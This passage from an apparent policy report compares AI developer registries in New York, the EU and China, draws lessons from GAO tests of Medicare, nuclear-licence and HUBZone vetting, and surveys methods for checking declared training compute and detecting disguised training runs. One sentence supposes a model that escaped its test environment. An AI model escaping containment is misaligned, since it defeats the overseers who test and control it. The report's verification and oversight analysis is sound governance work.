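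Older models, such as Llama 3.1 405B from 2024, may also be missing until 2 August 2027. According to the European Commission, the AI Act will apply from that date to general-purpose models that were on the market before 2 August 2025.

### The AI Office's compliance dialogues and powers

Providers' duties under the AI Act began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. During that year, the Commission's AI Office received information from providers and held "technical compliance dialogues" with them, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*. The talks were meant to improve how providers assess and reduce systemic risks. Most of the relevant providers had signed the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code that gives more detail on how to meet the Act's requirements.

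The AI Office prefers to assess compliance through talks with companies, which it plans to continue and perhaps intensify. Unlike a form, talks let staff ask follow-up questions, and a company may speak more openly when it doesn't expect a fine. But outsiders can't easily judge how thorough the talks are, because the Commission's account leaves out which companies took part, what information they provided and what they changed as a result. The talks are mainly about managing risk, so they may also do little to test whether a compute figure is right.

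If talks are not enough, the AI Office can now request information and access to a model for evaluations, and require a provider to reduce a risk. It can also ask the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and fine it up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, which would be up to $60 million for the chatbot company.

Access to the model is especially valuable because it lets officials gather evidence that the provider didn't write. If a provider reports that its model can't help with a cyberattack, for example, evaluators can try to make it do so. However, evaluations measure a model's abilities, and models with similar abilities can differ widely in training compute. To check a compute figure, the AI Office would need records of the training itself, and if it requests them from the provider, it is again relying on the provider.

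### China: filing by use

In China, whether developers must file depends on what their service does, such as whether it can influence public opinion. The government aimed the original rules mainly at recommendation systems like TikTok's. Before it wrote separate rules for generative AI, it extended the registry to systems that generate speech, text, images or video. As a result, the earlier rules already covered most of the algorithms under the generative AI rules, according to Convergence Analysis (2024).

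The chatbot company would submit basic data, including its name, the algorithm's area of application and a self-assessment report. Under the original rules, it has ten days after release to do so, so people may already be using a service when officials first see the filing. In New York and the EU, the duty to file can arise before training begins.

Convergence Analysis doesn't mention training compute among the data that Chinese providers submit. A small chatbot could therefore need a filing because many people use it for news, while a much larger model that a company trained purely for its own research might not. The Chinese registry is better suited to finding services that reach the public than to finding the largest training runs.

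The registry also has a different purpose from the American and European schemes. Convergence Analysis sees it mainly as a tool for aligning algorithms with the Chinese Communist Party's political and social agendas. Officials could examine a chatbot's political answers in great detail without checking its training compute or whether it could help someone build a weapon. A demanding Chinese review might therefore provide little information about the risks that concern New York and the EU.

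It is harder to judge how demanding the review is in practice, because Convergence Analysis describes what providers submit but not how the Cyberspace Administration examines it or how much testing comes before acceptance. Convergence Analysis expected the leading governments, including China's, to require more safety assessments and regular reports as AI became more capable, so its 2024 account may understate what Chinese providers now have to do.

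### How the three systems compare

| | New York | EU | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the filing is about | The company | The model | The algorithm and its use |
| Main contents | Names, addresses, owners, contact persons | Evidence that the model meets the threshold, and any argument for an exception | Provider's name, area of application, self-assessment |
| Deadline | Before developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state, from 1 January 2027 | Two weeks after the model meets the threshold or the provider learns that it will | Ten days after release, under the original rules |
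| Who receives it | DIGIT | European Commission, through its AI Office | Cyberspace Administration |
| Review of the filing | None prescribed | Commission rules on arguments for an exception; AI Office can follow up | Extent of official testing unclear |
| Evidence from outside the developer | None required for the filing | Alerts from the scientific panel; evaluations of the model | None in the self-assessment |
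| What the public should see | List of companies | List of models, if published | Lists of filings |

On paper, the EU has the deepest review of the three, because the Commission can question a provider's arguments and then examine the model. New York's disclosure statement is closer to a contact directory. Convergence Analysis also compares the EU's separate database of high-risk AI systems to a directory, which it sees as light tracking alongside much heavier duties. New York's statement could be useful in an emergency, such as a model attacking computer systems at night, because DIGIT would have three people to call and would know who owned the company.

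In all three systems, officials start with information the developer prepared. The EU goes furthest in adding other evidence, because experts on the scientific panel can alert officials and evaluators can test a model themselves. New York allows members of the public to report suspected safety incidents to DIGIT, so employees or users could also provide evidence. An evaluator may find that a model is dangerous, and an employee may report that it escaped a test environment, but neither arrangement gives officials an independent measurement of training compute when a developer files, so they have to rely on the developer's figure.

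New York has the clearest duty to publish, but its list will identify companies and not their models. A journalist could find a chatbot company there without learning how many frontier models it had trained or whether its latest model was above the threshold. The EU list would be more useful for looking up a particular model. If the model wasn't on it, though, the journalist couldn't tell whether the provider had failed to notify the Commission, the Commission had accepted an argument for an exception, or officials were keeping the entry confidential.

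## How deeply comparable schemes vet applicants, and what tests of that vetting found

New York's law doesn't specify how officials should check the names, addresses and ownership details they will receive. Older schemes collect the same details from doctors, users of radioactive material and government contractors. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for the US Congress, has tested how well officials check them. Its auditors compare registers with other databases, and its investigators sometimes apply for listings under the names of fictitious companies to see whether officials notice.

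Registration under these older schemes brings a benefit. A doctor who enrols in Medicare can bill the government, and a company with a nuclear materials licence can buy nuclear materials that unlicensed companies can't. Applicants therefore have more reason to lie than a frontier developer filing in New York does, and officials have had more reason to check their applications.

### What each check can catch

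Medicare is the federal health insurance programme for people aged 65 or over and for some younger people with disabilities or kidney failure. Doctors, hospitals and suppliers of equipment such as wheelchairs must enrol before they can bill it. About 1.8 million had enrolled by December 2014, according to GAO's *Medicare Program* (2015). The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, projected 29,000 to 44,000 new enrolments a month for 2015. It estimated that about $60 billion of the $554 billion Medicare paid out in fiscal year 2014 was improper, a figure that includes honest mistakes as well as fraud.

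Private contractors process the applications for CMS. They make sure the form is complete, then check what it says. The table lists the steps in this kind of screening.

| Check | What it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Identity, against government records | Invented people, unregistered companies, applicants who have died | A legally registered company that exists only on paper |
| Address, against postal records | Places that don't exist or have stood empty | A real building where the applicant does no business |
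| Licence status, with the issuing body | Expired or revoked licences | Disciplinary action in another state |
| Ownership, from a list of everyone above a set stake | A banned owner behind a new company name | Owners the applicant leaves off the list |
| Criminal record, by name or fingerprint | Past convictions | People without a conviction |
| Exclusion lists of banned parties | Known offenders who reapply | First-time offenders, and names that don't quite match |
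| Site visit | Empty premises, missing staff or equipment | Anything that changes after the visit |

Most of these checks compare the applicant's claims with a record that someone else holds, so they are only as reliable as that record. On a site visit, an official gathers new evidence instead, but visits are slow and expensive.

### Medicare's three risk tiers

CMS can't visit 1.8 million doctors and businesses. Under the Affordable Care Act of 2010, it sorts them into three tiers according to the risk of fraud, waste and abuse, and reserves the more expensive checks for the upper two. These were the tiers as of 2015:

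| Tier | Who belongs to it | Checks | Number, January 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited | Doctors, medical groups, hospitals | Address, licence, death records, exclusion lists | 1,649,779 |
| Moderate | Ambulance companies, hospices, independent laboratories, physical therapists; home health agencies and equipment suppliers already enrolled | The same, plus an unannounced site visit | 179,930 |
| High | Newly enrolling home health agencies and equipment suppliers | The same as moderate, plus fingerprint checks on everyone who owns 5 per cent or more | 18,391 |

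The tier depends mainly on the type of business. CMS can move an applicant to a higher tier, for example if the government has previously excluded it from Medicare, but a dishonest doctor with no such history gets the same light screening as an honest one. About 89 per cent of those enrolled were in the limited tier and would probably never receive a visit. GAO accepted that restricting visits to the upper tiers was practical and cost-effective, but this leaves Medicare dependent on the cheaper checks for 1.6 million entries.

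### Why ineligible addresses passed

To test the address check, GAO ran the 980,974 practice addresses from the spring 2013 enrolment database through a US Postal Service tool that CMS wasn't using. The tool flagged 105,234 of them, about 11 per cent, as vacant, invalid or belonging to a business that handles other people's mail. A flagged address may still be legitimate, because a hospital that distributes mail to its staff can count as a mail-handling business.

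The auditors therefore drew a random sample of 496 flagged addresses and checked each one using online maps, web searches or a visit. They sampled separately from nine groups, defined by type of flag and type of applicant, to get enough cases of each kind. They estimated that 22 per cent of the flagged addresses, or about 23,400, were potentially ineligible and 38 per cent were probably valid. The checks were inconclusive for the remaining 40 per cent. The margin of error was up to 10 percentage points either way.

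The 23,400 addresses are 22 per cent of those the tool flagged, but only about 2.3 per cent of all addresses in the Medicare database. If all the unsettled addresses were ineligible too, the share of the whole database would be about 6.7 per cent. It could be higher still, because the auditors did not sample the roughly 876,000 addresses that the tool didn't flag. The tool probably wouldn't flag an applicant who gave the address of a real, occupied building but never worked there.

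Many of the 23,400 addresses were probably clerical errors. About 19,900 were "invalid", which can simply mean that someone left out a street number or mistyped the address. About 17,900 had no associated Medicare claims between 2005 and 2013. But about 2,600 belonged to doctors or businesses with claims of $500,000 or more, although some of that money may relate to a second, valid address.

CMS missed these addresses because its software, Finalist, corrected spelling and postcodes but did not flag addresses that were vacant, invalid or rented mailboxes. CMS had blocked applicants from entering post office boxes and believed this was enough, but some private mailbox shops give customers a street address and suite number, which looks like an office. The auditors found 46 such addresses in their sample, and one of the doctors or businesses using them had received about $592,000 from Medicare.

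CMS also weakened the check in March 2014 to process applications faster. Contractors had been phoning the applicant's business and searching online directories. Under the new guidance, they only had to phone the contact person named on the application and run Finalist, unless the software couldn't standardise the address. In such a call, the applicant is mostly confirming its own claim. Two applicants in the sample passed this check in 2014 with mailbox shops as their practice addresses. Another passed in January 2015 with the address of a hospital that no longer existed. GAO staff had visited a month earlier and found a demolition site.

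Visits were more informative but did not settle every case. The auditors visited 30 flagged locations near their own offices and the contractors' offices. They confirmed a legitimate business at two, judged 11 to be vacant and six to be ineligible mailbox shops, and couldn't reach a conclusion about the other 11. One equipment supplier had its address at a "virtual office", a service that rents out mailboxes, phone answering and shared workspace. A contractor's full inspection found that the supplier was eligible for Medicare, although it was in a different suite from the one on record.

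The Department of Health and Human Services, which oversees CMS, at first refused to restore the older checks because it considered them redundant, but it later introduced stronger ones. According to GAO's follow-up, CMS had replaced Finalist by January 2016 with software that flags doubtful addresses, and from December 2016 a flag normally led to a site visit. If the applicant fails the visit, the contractor should deny the application. A doctor in the limited tier can now receive a visit because of evidence about that particular doctor, which partly offsets the crudeness of sorting by business type. GAO closed its recommendations as implemented, which confirms that the procedures changed but doesn't show how many bad addresses they have removed.

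### Licences, deaths and exclusions

For licences, the auditors compared all of the roughly 1.3 million enrolled physicians with the disciplinary records of the Federation of State Medical Boards. They checked the reliability of the data by tracing 153 randomly chosen licences back to the state boards. They found 321 physicians who had lost a licence or had it suspended over the previous ten years for conduct such as assault, fraud or patient abuse. CMS's contractors had dealt with 174 of them properly. The other 147, about one in 8,800 enrolled physicians, had stayed in Medicare for months afterwards or were still there. Medicare had paid 47 of these 147 about $2.6 million during periods when it could have barred them.

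Contractors had missed these cases because they checked physicians' licences only in the state where they planned to practise, and verified only the disciplinary actions that applicants reported themselves. One physician lost the right to practise in California in 2008 because of sexual misconduct, obtained a licence in Missouri and enrolled in Medicare there in 2010. He didn't report the suspension, and the Missouri board had never disciplined him, so the contractor didn't find out about it. He billed Medicare for about $113,000 in his first year. According to GAO, CMS has since added the Federation's records to its automated screening, so it no longer relies on physicians to report licences in other states.

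The checks for deaths and exclusions worked much better. The auditors found 460 doctors and businesses, out of about 1.7 million, whom official records listed as dead and 40 whom the government had banned from health programmes. These checks probably work well because federal agencies already hold the lists and can match them by Social Security number. Even so, Medicare paid 16 of the 40 banned parties about $8.5 million, more than three times what it paid the 47 physicians.

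GAO's *Medicare Program* (2016), a later testimony to Congress, lists criminal records alongside addresses and licences as areas where CMS's verification fell short.

### Undercover tests of nuclear licensing

When auditors compare a register with other records, they find only the entries that conflict with those records. Undercover applications test whether vetting catches false claims that other records don't contradict. GAO has used this method several times on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses companies to hold radioactive material for purposes such as treating cancer and inspecting welds. Most states issue these licences themselves under an agreement with the NRC. The material is divided into five categories, with category 1 the most dangerous. The tests mainly concerned category 3, which can cause permanent injury.

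In the first test of applicant vetting, investigators applied for licenses for two fictitious companies. Kutz, Aloise and Cooney (2007) told the Senate in *Nuclear Security* that the NRC had licensed one of them about four weeks after it applied, without visiting it. NRC guidance suggested 12 checks, including a web search and a site visit, but examiners could skip them if they saw nothing suspicious. The second company applied to a state that always visited new applicants, and the investigators withdrew the application when the examiner said that she would inspect the premises.

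The NRC suspended this part of its licensing programme on 1 June 2007 and issued stricter guidance 11 days later. The NRC (2007) publicly promised to either visit new applicants or require them to prove their identity in person. It also played down the risk from the materials, describing it as small.

GAO's *Nuclear Security* (2016) describes how investigators tested the new procedures in 2015 with three more fictitious companies. The results showed that how well an official carries out a site visit matters as much as whether one takes place. Two companies failed to get a licence because officials asked searching questions during the visit. The third succeeded because the official accepted the investigators' assurances without examining key aspects of the business, even though the investigators had not made any of the companies' premises look like a working business.

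The NRC responded by writing to the 37 states that then issued licences and by adding training. Since 2019 its guidance has required an in-person visit to every unknown applicant, including questions about security. It also drafted a stricter rule, but the commissioners split two to two and the rule lapsed in 2024.

GAO's *Preventing a Dirty Bomb* (2022) reports a third test, which is often grouped with the other two but examined sellers' checks on buyers rather than officials' vetting of applicants. The investigators did not apply for a licence. They showed forged ones to two sellers, and both sold and shipped category 3 material, which the investigators refused on delivery and sent back. Sellers could confirm a buyer's licence for categories 1 and 2 through an NRC system, but they didn't have to do so for category 3. According to GAO, many couldn't have done so anyway, because 30 of the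 39 states that issued licences by then did not enter their category 3 licences in the system's database.

The NRC agreed that sellers should have to check licences, but that requirement was in the rule that lapsed. In March 2026, GAO still listed as open both that recommendation and another to make licences harder to forge. The NRC expected to finish testing new security features by March 2027. GAO's second *Preventing a Dirty Bomb* report found that the NRC had not implemented 11 of the 18 recommendations made between 2012 and 2024. CMS, by comparison, implemented all three of the address and licence recommendations within about 18 months.

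### Undercover tests of small-business certification

The HUBZone programme gives small firms in economically distressed areas preferential access to federal contracts. These contracts were worth nearly $3 billion in fiscal year 2009, according to GAO's *Small Business Administration* (2010). The Small Business Administration (SBA) certifies the firms.

Investigators applied on behalf of four fictitious firms, and the SBA certified all four, according to GAO's *HUBZone Program* (2008). The investigators found that the SBA had no effective programme for preventing fraud. In 2010 they applied on behalf of another four and concluded that the scheme was still vulnerable.

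GAO also investigated real firms, starting with 17 selected by criteria such as whether they had received HUBZone contracts. By March 2009 it had found 29 firms in five metropolitan areas that had made fraudulent or inaccurate statements to enter the programme or stay in it. These cases show that real companies were getting past the same weak checks, which tests with fictitious firms could not show.

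### Why these tests don't measure fraud

An undercover test shows that a false application can succeed, but not how many entries on the register are false. The second figure also depends on how many dishonest people apply:

Share of listings that are false = (f × m) / (f × m + (1 − f) × g)

Here f is the share of applications that are false, m is the share of false applications that officials approve, and g is the share of genuine applications that they approve. An undercover test provides evidence only about m. If officials approve everyone, m and g both equal 1, and the share of listings that are false equals f. Investigators would then get the same test result whether one listing in 1,000 was false or one in ten.

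The tests are also too small to estimate m precisely. Nuclear officials approved one of three applications in the 2015 test, and the standard 95 per cent confidence interval for that result runs from about 1 to 91 per cent. The SBA approved all four of its applications, which gives an interval of 40 to 100 per cent. These intervals are valid only if the applications were a random sample of possible frauds, and they weren't. In 2007, for example, the investigators chose two states because they were close to Washington.

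Unlike real fraudsters, investigators don't risk prison for a false statement, so their tests can't show how many people the penalties deter. But a criminal with more money at stake might prepare more carefully than the investigators did. GAO did not try to project the results of its 2010 HUBZone work beyond its own tests.

One successful test is still enough to expose a gap in a procedure. In 2007 the NRC licensed a company that existed only on paper because NRC guidance let examiners skip the site visit, and any other applicant could have used the same gap. The NRC was therefore right to suspend licensing after a single approval, without waiting to learn how common fraud was.

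The Medicare address study, by contrast, used a random sample that supports an estimate for all 105,234 flagged addresses. But it estimated ineligible addresses rather than fraud, and many of those addresses belonged to people who had moved or made a typing error. To measure fraud, auditors would have to draw a random sample from everyone on a register, flagged or not, and investigate each case in depth. Officials would not need to sample a register of a dozen AI companies, because they could investigate them all.

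### Which AI applicants need this kind of screening

There are few frontier developers, and most are famous. Inventing a company large enough for New York's list would be very hard, because such a company has customers, staff and tax records. New York also has little need for Medicare's screening tiers, because identity and address checks would rarely find anything, and a visit to a developer's head office would not show how much compute was used to train its last model.

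Screening would help most with the ownership details in New York's filing. A private company must name its owners at a 5 per cent stake, the same threshold at which Medicare fingerprints the owners of high-risk businesses. Fingerprints would be of limited use here because they can reveal convictions but not whether a fund is investing for someone else. Officials would learn more by comparing the list of owners with company registers and investment records.

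Auditors, resellers of computing power, and shell companies that buy chips for someone else pose a bigger risk of false identity than developers do. They can be small, new and unknown, and approval gives them access or business. The NRC's practice of visiting every unknown applicant would suit them better than Medicare's sorting by business type, because a new reseller and an established one may need very different treatment. Officials would need training for these visits, since poor questioning allowed one of the three nuclear applications to succeed. They would also need to understand that a visit can confirm that an auditing firm has an office and staff, but not that the staff can evaluate a model.

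If several states set up AI registers, they could repeat the mistake that let the Californian physician enrol from Missouri. A company penalised in one state could file in another without disclosing the penalty, and officials there would not find it in their own records. A shared list of penalties would fix this cheaply, and Medicare's experience with exclusion lists suggests that officials would use it well.

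In the 2022 test, the two sellers of radioactive material did not confirm the licences they saw. The digital certificates that McKernon and colleagues proposed for registered AI developers could fail in the same way, because a certificate protects a customer only if the customer confirms it with the register. The duty on business users to check the register would therefore matter more than the design of the certificate.

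## Checking whether a declared training run is accurate

According to Erben and colleagues, a developer can escape the EU's duties for models with systemic risk by reporting less training compute than it used or by leaving out a training run altogether. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), a working paper by Baker, Kulp and colleagues, similarly separates checking that declared uses of compute are accurate from checking that there are no undeclared ones. Under-reporting is usually easier to investigate than an undeclared run, because officials already have a company, a model and a figure to check.

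A developer whose figure for training compute is below 10^25 FLOP sends no notification, but it should still have a record of the figure. The AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to document their training compute, training time and known or estimated energy consumption, and the Commission can request those documents. In New York, officials would have to obtain a figure before they could check it.

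| Method | Evidence | What officials can learn | Main source of error | Legal position in the EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing two estimates | Chip records; parameter and token counts | Whether the developer's figures are consistent | The developer supplies both | Commission can request documents |
| Energy records | Electricity used during training | Roughly how long the chips ran | Energy per operation varies; other work also uses power | Documents include an energy figure, which may be an estimate |
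| Cloud records | Billing, chip-hours, network activity | An upper limit on the size of the run | Unknown utilisation | Authority over cloud companies unclear |
| Benchmark results | The model's test scores | Roughly how much compute such scores usually take | Some developers are unusually efficient | No special power needed for a public model |
| Whistleblowers | Staff testimony and documents | Which figure is false | Someone has to come forward | EU whistleblower directive applies |
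| Logs on the chip | Records the chip makes of its own activity | What ran, and for how long | Tampering; chips without logging | Would need new law and international cooperation |

### Two figures from the same company

Suppose a developer documents a dense model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens. By the parameter method, training took 9 × 10^24 FLOP, 10 per cent below the threshold. The developer also reports that it used 8,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 33 days at 40 per cent utilisation. By the hardware method, the total is also about 9 × 10^24 FLOP.

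Suppose the developer trained for 66 days on 30 trillion tokens but halved both numbers in its documents. The true total would be 1.8 × 10^25, but the two estimates would still match. Agreement between two estimates is strong evidence only if their errors are independent, and here one company supplied all the inputs. Erben and colleagues concede that this comparison can't detect fraudulent reporting. It can catch honest mistakes and some false declarations whose figures don't fit together.

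If the developer had halved only the token count, the hardware method would give 1.8 × 10^25 and the parameter method 9 × 10^24. Officials would have to decide whether a twofold gap is meaningful. The table shows how they might interpret different hardware estimates when the parameter estimate is 9 × 10^24.

| Hardware estimate (FLOP) | Gap | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 × 10^25 | 1.1 | At the threshold, but well within honest error |
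| 1.3 × 10^25 | 1.4 | The average gap between the two methods |
| 1.8 × 10^25 | 2 | About the largest gap in earlier research |
| 9.0 × 10^25 | 10 | Any larger gap is evidence of non-compliance, according to Erben and colleagues |

The tenfold test is a sensible standard for accusing a company, since honest error is unlikely to explain such a large gap. But it would be too lenient for deciding whom to question, because a company could pass it with a hardware estimate nine times the EU threshold. Officials could ask for an explanation at a much smaller gap, particularly when one estimate is above the threshold and the other below. Erben and colleagues would let them request the inputs behind each estimate.

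Some gaps arise innocently because chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory. The parameter formula leaves out this repetition, while a count of all the chips' calculations includes it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), by Scher and Thiergart, gives the example of a company that declares a run of 10^25 FLOP although its chips performed 1.5 × 10^25. Officials need to know which quantity a developer has reported before they compare it with other figures.

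Verifiers can also replace some of the developer's inputs with their own. With access to the model's weights, they could count the parameters themselves, but they would still need other evidence for the number of training tokens, such as the developer's data records.

### Energy records

Electricity bills are useful because another company usually issues them. Suppose each chip, with its share of the servers and cooling, draws 1.4 kilowatts. The 8,000 chips would use about 8.9 gigawatt-hours in 33 days and 17.7 in 66. If the developer declared 33 days of training but the bills showed 17.7 gigawatt-hours, it would have to explain what the chips were doing for the rest of the time.

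The developer might truthfully answer that the chips were serving customers. Energy records can show that a data centre was busy, but total consumption doesn't show whether the chips were training a model or running one. The energy figure in the developer's documents is even weaker evidence, because it may be an estimate, and if the developer calculated it from the declared compute, it adds no independent information.

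Energy use is also hard to convert into a number of operations, because the energy per operation depends on the number format, the data and the chip's voltage. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) measured a range from 0.8 to 19.5 trillionths of a joule per operation across formats on Nvidia A100 chips. Even within one 16-bit format, the energy varied twofold.

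They used these measurements to calculate how much undeclared work an energy reading would fail to rule out. There are two limits:

Hidden work ≤ the smaller of E / r and T × F

E is the energy that declared work might not account for, and r is the least energy a hidden operation can use. T is the time the declared work leaves free, and F is the chip's peak speed for the hidden work. Available energy sets the first limit, and available capacity sets the second.

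Kimpson and colleagues express hidden work as a share of what the chip could do at full speed in the declared number format. If officials know only that format and the energy used, the upper bound is 1.16, so they can't rule out hidden work that exceeds the chip's full capacity in that format. This worst case combines several unfavourable assumptions that may never hold together, but in a test, the researchers ran hidden work worth 0.41 of capacity without exceeding the energy limit for honest work.

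The bound falls to 0.059 only if officials rerun the declared work on similar hardware, know the chips' clock speed, and can assume that any hidden work resembled certain tested calculations. They have no deployable way to observe the clock speed independently, and without that observation the bound stays at about 1 even if they rerun the work.

For the example developer, full capacity over 33 days is about 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP. If the A100 results applied to its H100 cluster, up to 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP of hidden work could pass the basic energy check. Up to 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP could pass the strict version, still enough to put a run declared at 9 × 10^24 FLOP just over the threshold. It is not known whether the results apply to that cluster, because Kimpson and colleagues tested single chips, read the energy from the chips' own counters and did not calculate a bound for a whole data centre.

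Energy records are therefore more useful for checking running time than for measuring FLOP. They could show that a cluster was busy for twice as long as its owner says, but they can't settle a dispute over a difference of 10 or 20 per cent.

### Billing and workload data from cloud providers

Many developers rent their chips from cloud providers, and *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim et al., 2024) proposes that these providers help verify what their customers do. Erben and colleagues describe how this could work for a compute declaration. The provider would use data it already collects for billing and performance monitoring to tell the regulator how much computing a customer had used and what kind of work the customer appeared to be doing.

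The hardware a customer rents often makes it clear what kind of work the customer is doing. A customer that rents tens of thousands of AI chips on a fast network for several weeks is probably training a large model. Data on what individual machines are doing could make the classification more precise.

The regulator estimates the amount of computation by multiplying the chips' combined peak speed by the rental time and an assumed utilisation. In the example, 33 days comes to 6.3 million chip-hours and 66 days to 12.7 million. An invoice for 12.7 million chip-hours would directly contradict the developer's account. The cloud provider's record is also better evidence than the developer's because it was the basis for a real payment.

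Utilisation is still uncertain. At 20 per cent, 12.7 million chip-hours amounts to 9 × 10^24 FLOP, and at 60 per cent to 2.7 × 10^25. Both rates are within the usual range for language models, so the invoice could show that the developer misreported its running time without proving that the model was above the threshold. Records of data traffic within and between machines would narrow the estimate. Even then, according to Erben and colleagues, the result is only an upper limit on the training run's compute, because some of the rented capacity may have gone to other work.

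A cloud provider knows only about its own machines, so if a developer uses several providers, officials would need records from all of them. Erben and colleagues consider this technically feasible, since providers already hold much of the data, but say the legal authority to demand it is unclear.

The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, describes a check that starts before training. Developers would notify their government or an international body of a large run, and cloud providers would confirm the notification before granting access to the chips. The board considers this technically feasible. Officials could then compare the planned figure with later billing records, but the check would depend on providers turning away customers who hadn't notified anyone.

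### Benchmark results and whistleblowers

Officials can also check a model's declared compute against its performance, because compute helps to predict average scores on standard tests. If a model scores far above others with the same declared compute, officials could ask why. Erben and colleagues suggest this method for spot checks on models whose declared compute is clearly below the threshold. Anyone with access to the model can run the tests, wherever the developer trained it.

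The error is large, though. Estimates cited by Heim and Koessler suggest that post-training can be worth a five- to twentyfold increase in compute. If so, a model honestly declared at 9 × 10^24 FLOP could perform like one trained with 4.5 × 10^25 to 1.8 × 10^26 FLOP. A surprising score is a reason to request documents, but on its own it is very weak evidence of a false declaration.

Whistleblowers can provide direct knowledge of how a company produced its figure, which the other methods lack. An engineer might know that the official total left out a month of training and might have the original logs. Employees of cloud providers could notice that a customer's declaration doesn't match its usage. The AI Act applies the EU's 2019 directive on protecting people who report breaches of EU law. Erben and colleagues leave open whether compute reporting needs further protection.

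No error rate exists for whistleblowing as a check on declarations. Few people may know the true total, and those who do may have signed confidentiality agreements or own shares in the company. An accusation can be mistaken, so officials would have to check it against records. If nobody comes forward, that is only weak evidence that the declaration was accurate.

### Chip logs and accounting for all capacity

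Shavit proposed a more ambitious system in 2023. As Erben and colleagues summarise it, chips would log their own activity, regulators would regularly inspect the logs, and a monitoring scheme would track chips through the supply chain. Tracking is necessary because logs are of limited use if inspectors don't know which chips should have them. Such a system could detect both understated and undeclared runs. But Erben and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the technology was not yet available, and that full adoption would require cooperation between governments, chipmakers, cloud providers and developers around the world.

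Logs could support what Scher and Thiergart call compute accounting. The operator of a data centre shows what its chips were doing, officials rerun part of that work to check it, and everyone compares the total with the data centre's capacity. In the example, the developer would have to account for all 66 days. If it said the chips served customers for 33 of them, it would need evidence of that work too. This would close the gap left by energy and billing records, which let a developer explain away busy chips without proof.

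*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), by Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, proposes hardware that produces receipts for each workload. The developer could add up the receipts to show that none of the work contributed to a run above the threshold, without handing over its model. Scher and Thiergart rate compute accounting as moderately feasible within a year, but their rating refers to partial reruns and workload classification, and much of the verification hardware that Petrie and colleagues describe has yet to be built.

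Utilisation also complicates the accounting. Chips that run at 40 per cent of their peak speed leave 60 per cent of their theoretical capacity unused, and a regulator has to distinguish ordinary waiting time from undeclared work. A realistic capacity limit would have to come from tests on similar clusters, because the theoretical maximum would leave too much capacity unexplained.

### What researchers have demonstrated

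Most experiments so far test only whether an outsider can recognise training, and don't measure FLOP. They could still help check a declaration, because a regulator that knew when a cluster was training could check the running time, which is one of the inputs to the hardware method.

In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026), Rahman and Tajdari tried to detect training from nine readings that Nvidia chips already provide, including power draw, temperature and memory use. They took the readings once a second, without access to the model, code or training data. Their classifier was correct about 98 per cent of the time on average, but it detected only 43 per cent of training in the hardest case, where the operator had disguised it.

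Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) point out in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* that a dishonest operator could falsify these readings, because software under the operator's control collects them. A better classifier wouldn't fix this. They instead clamped a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 chip. From five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 other kinds of work, they distinguished between training a model, running one and non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy.

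The researchers also tested four ways of disguising training. They trained the detector on disguised examples, then tested it each time on a method left out of its training. It caught at least 99 per cent of cases for three of the methods. For the fourth it caught 48 to 88 per cent, depending on the model, and at least 98 per cent once they added a further rule. Disguise also slowed training by 28 to 69 per cent. But the models had at most 21 billion parameters and ran on a single chip, while a frontier run uses thousands of chips.

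In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) recorded the permitted work and had a detector flag anything else, rather than teaching it what prohibited training looks like. The detector caught all 188 episodes of training that he scored within otherwise permitted work, typically after three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

One false alarm is too few to give a reliable rate. But if each of 8,000 separately monitored chips raised a false alarm every 8.8 hours, inspectors would receive about 900 an hour, so they would have to combine signals from many chips before investigating. The model in this experiment had only 168 million parameters, and it is unclear how well the method would work on much larger models.

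The approach relies on an honest recording of the permitted work. When Kimpson left idle time out of the recording, the detector treated nearly all idle time as suspicious, which inspectors would soon notice. A contaminated recording was more dangerous, because the detector could miss training without raising any alarm on permitted work. Inspectors can guard against some of these failures by running known training and checking that the detector flags it. In one test, a working detector flagged all of the known training and a faulty one flagged only 0.17 per cent, but this check did not expose every kind of contamination.

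A meter on a data centre's main power supply would be less intrusive than a probe on every chip. Large training runs alternate between heavy calculation and communication among chips about once a second, so their power draw rises and falls. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) built a detector for this rhythm that needs only two readings a second. It detected at least 96 per cent of undisguised training runs, with a false alarm rate of 1 per cent.

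The strongest disguise tested hid training in up to 73 per cent of five-minute observations, but over a whole day the detector caught at least 87 per cent of the disguised runs. Small-scale training tests suggested that a developer using this disguise would need about two to four times as much compute to reach the same result. These figures are promising, but the power data were simulated, and nobody has confirmed the results at a real data centre. The detector is also triggered by other work with a similar pattern of power use.

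*AIBoMGen* (2026) presents a prototype platform that runs an engineer's training job and produces a signed record of the data, settings and resulting model. A verifier can then check whether anyone has altered the record or the files. The prototype handles only small tasks with tables and images. To give regulators independent evidence about a frontier model, someone other than the developer would also have to control the platform or be able to audit it.

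### What remains a design

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) specifies a device that would record a fingerprint of all data entering and leaving a data centre. Each fingerprint, or hash, is a short code calculated from the data, and any change to the data would almost certainly change the code. The auditor would receive only the hashes. It could later pick some at random and require the developer to send the original data to a secure facility, where staff could rerun the work and compare the results.

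Random selection means that the auditor need not check everything. The chance of finding at least one false record is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

If one training record in 1,000 is false, checking 3,200 records chosen at random gives a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one false record, however many records there are. This assumes that rerunning the recorded calculation correctly identifies a false record, which is difficult because the same AI calculation doesn't always produce exactly the same output.

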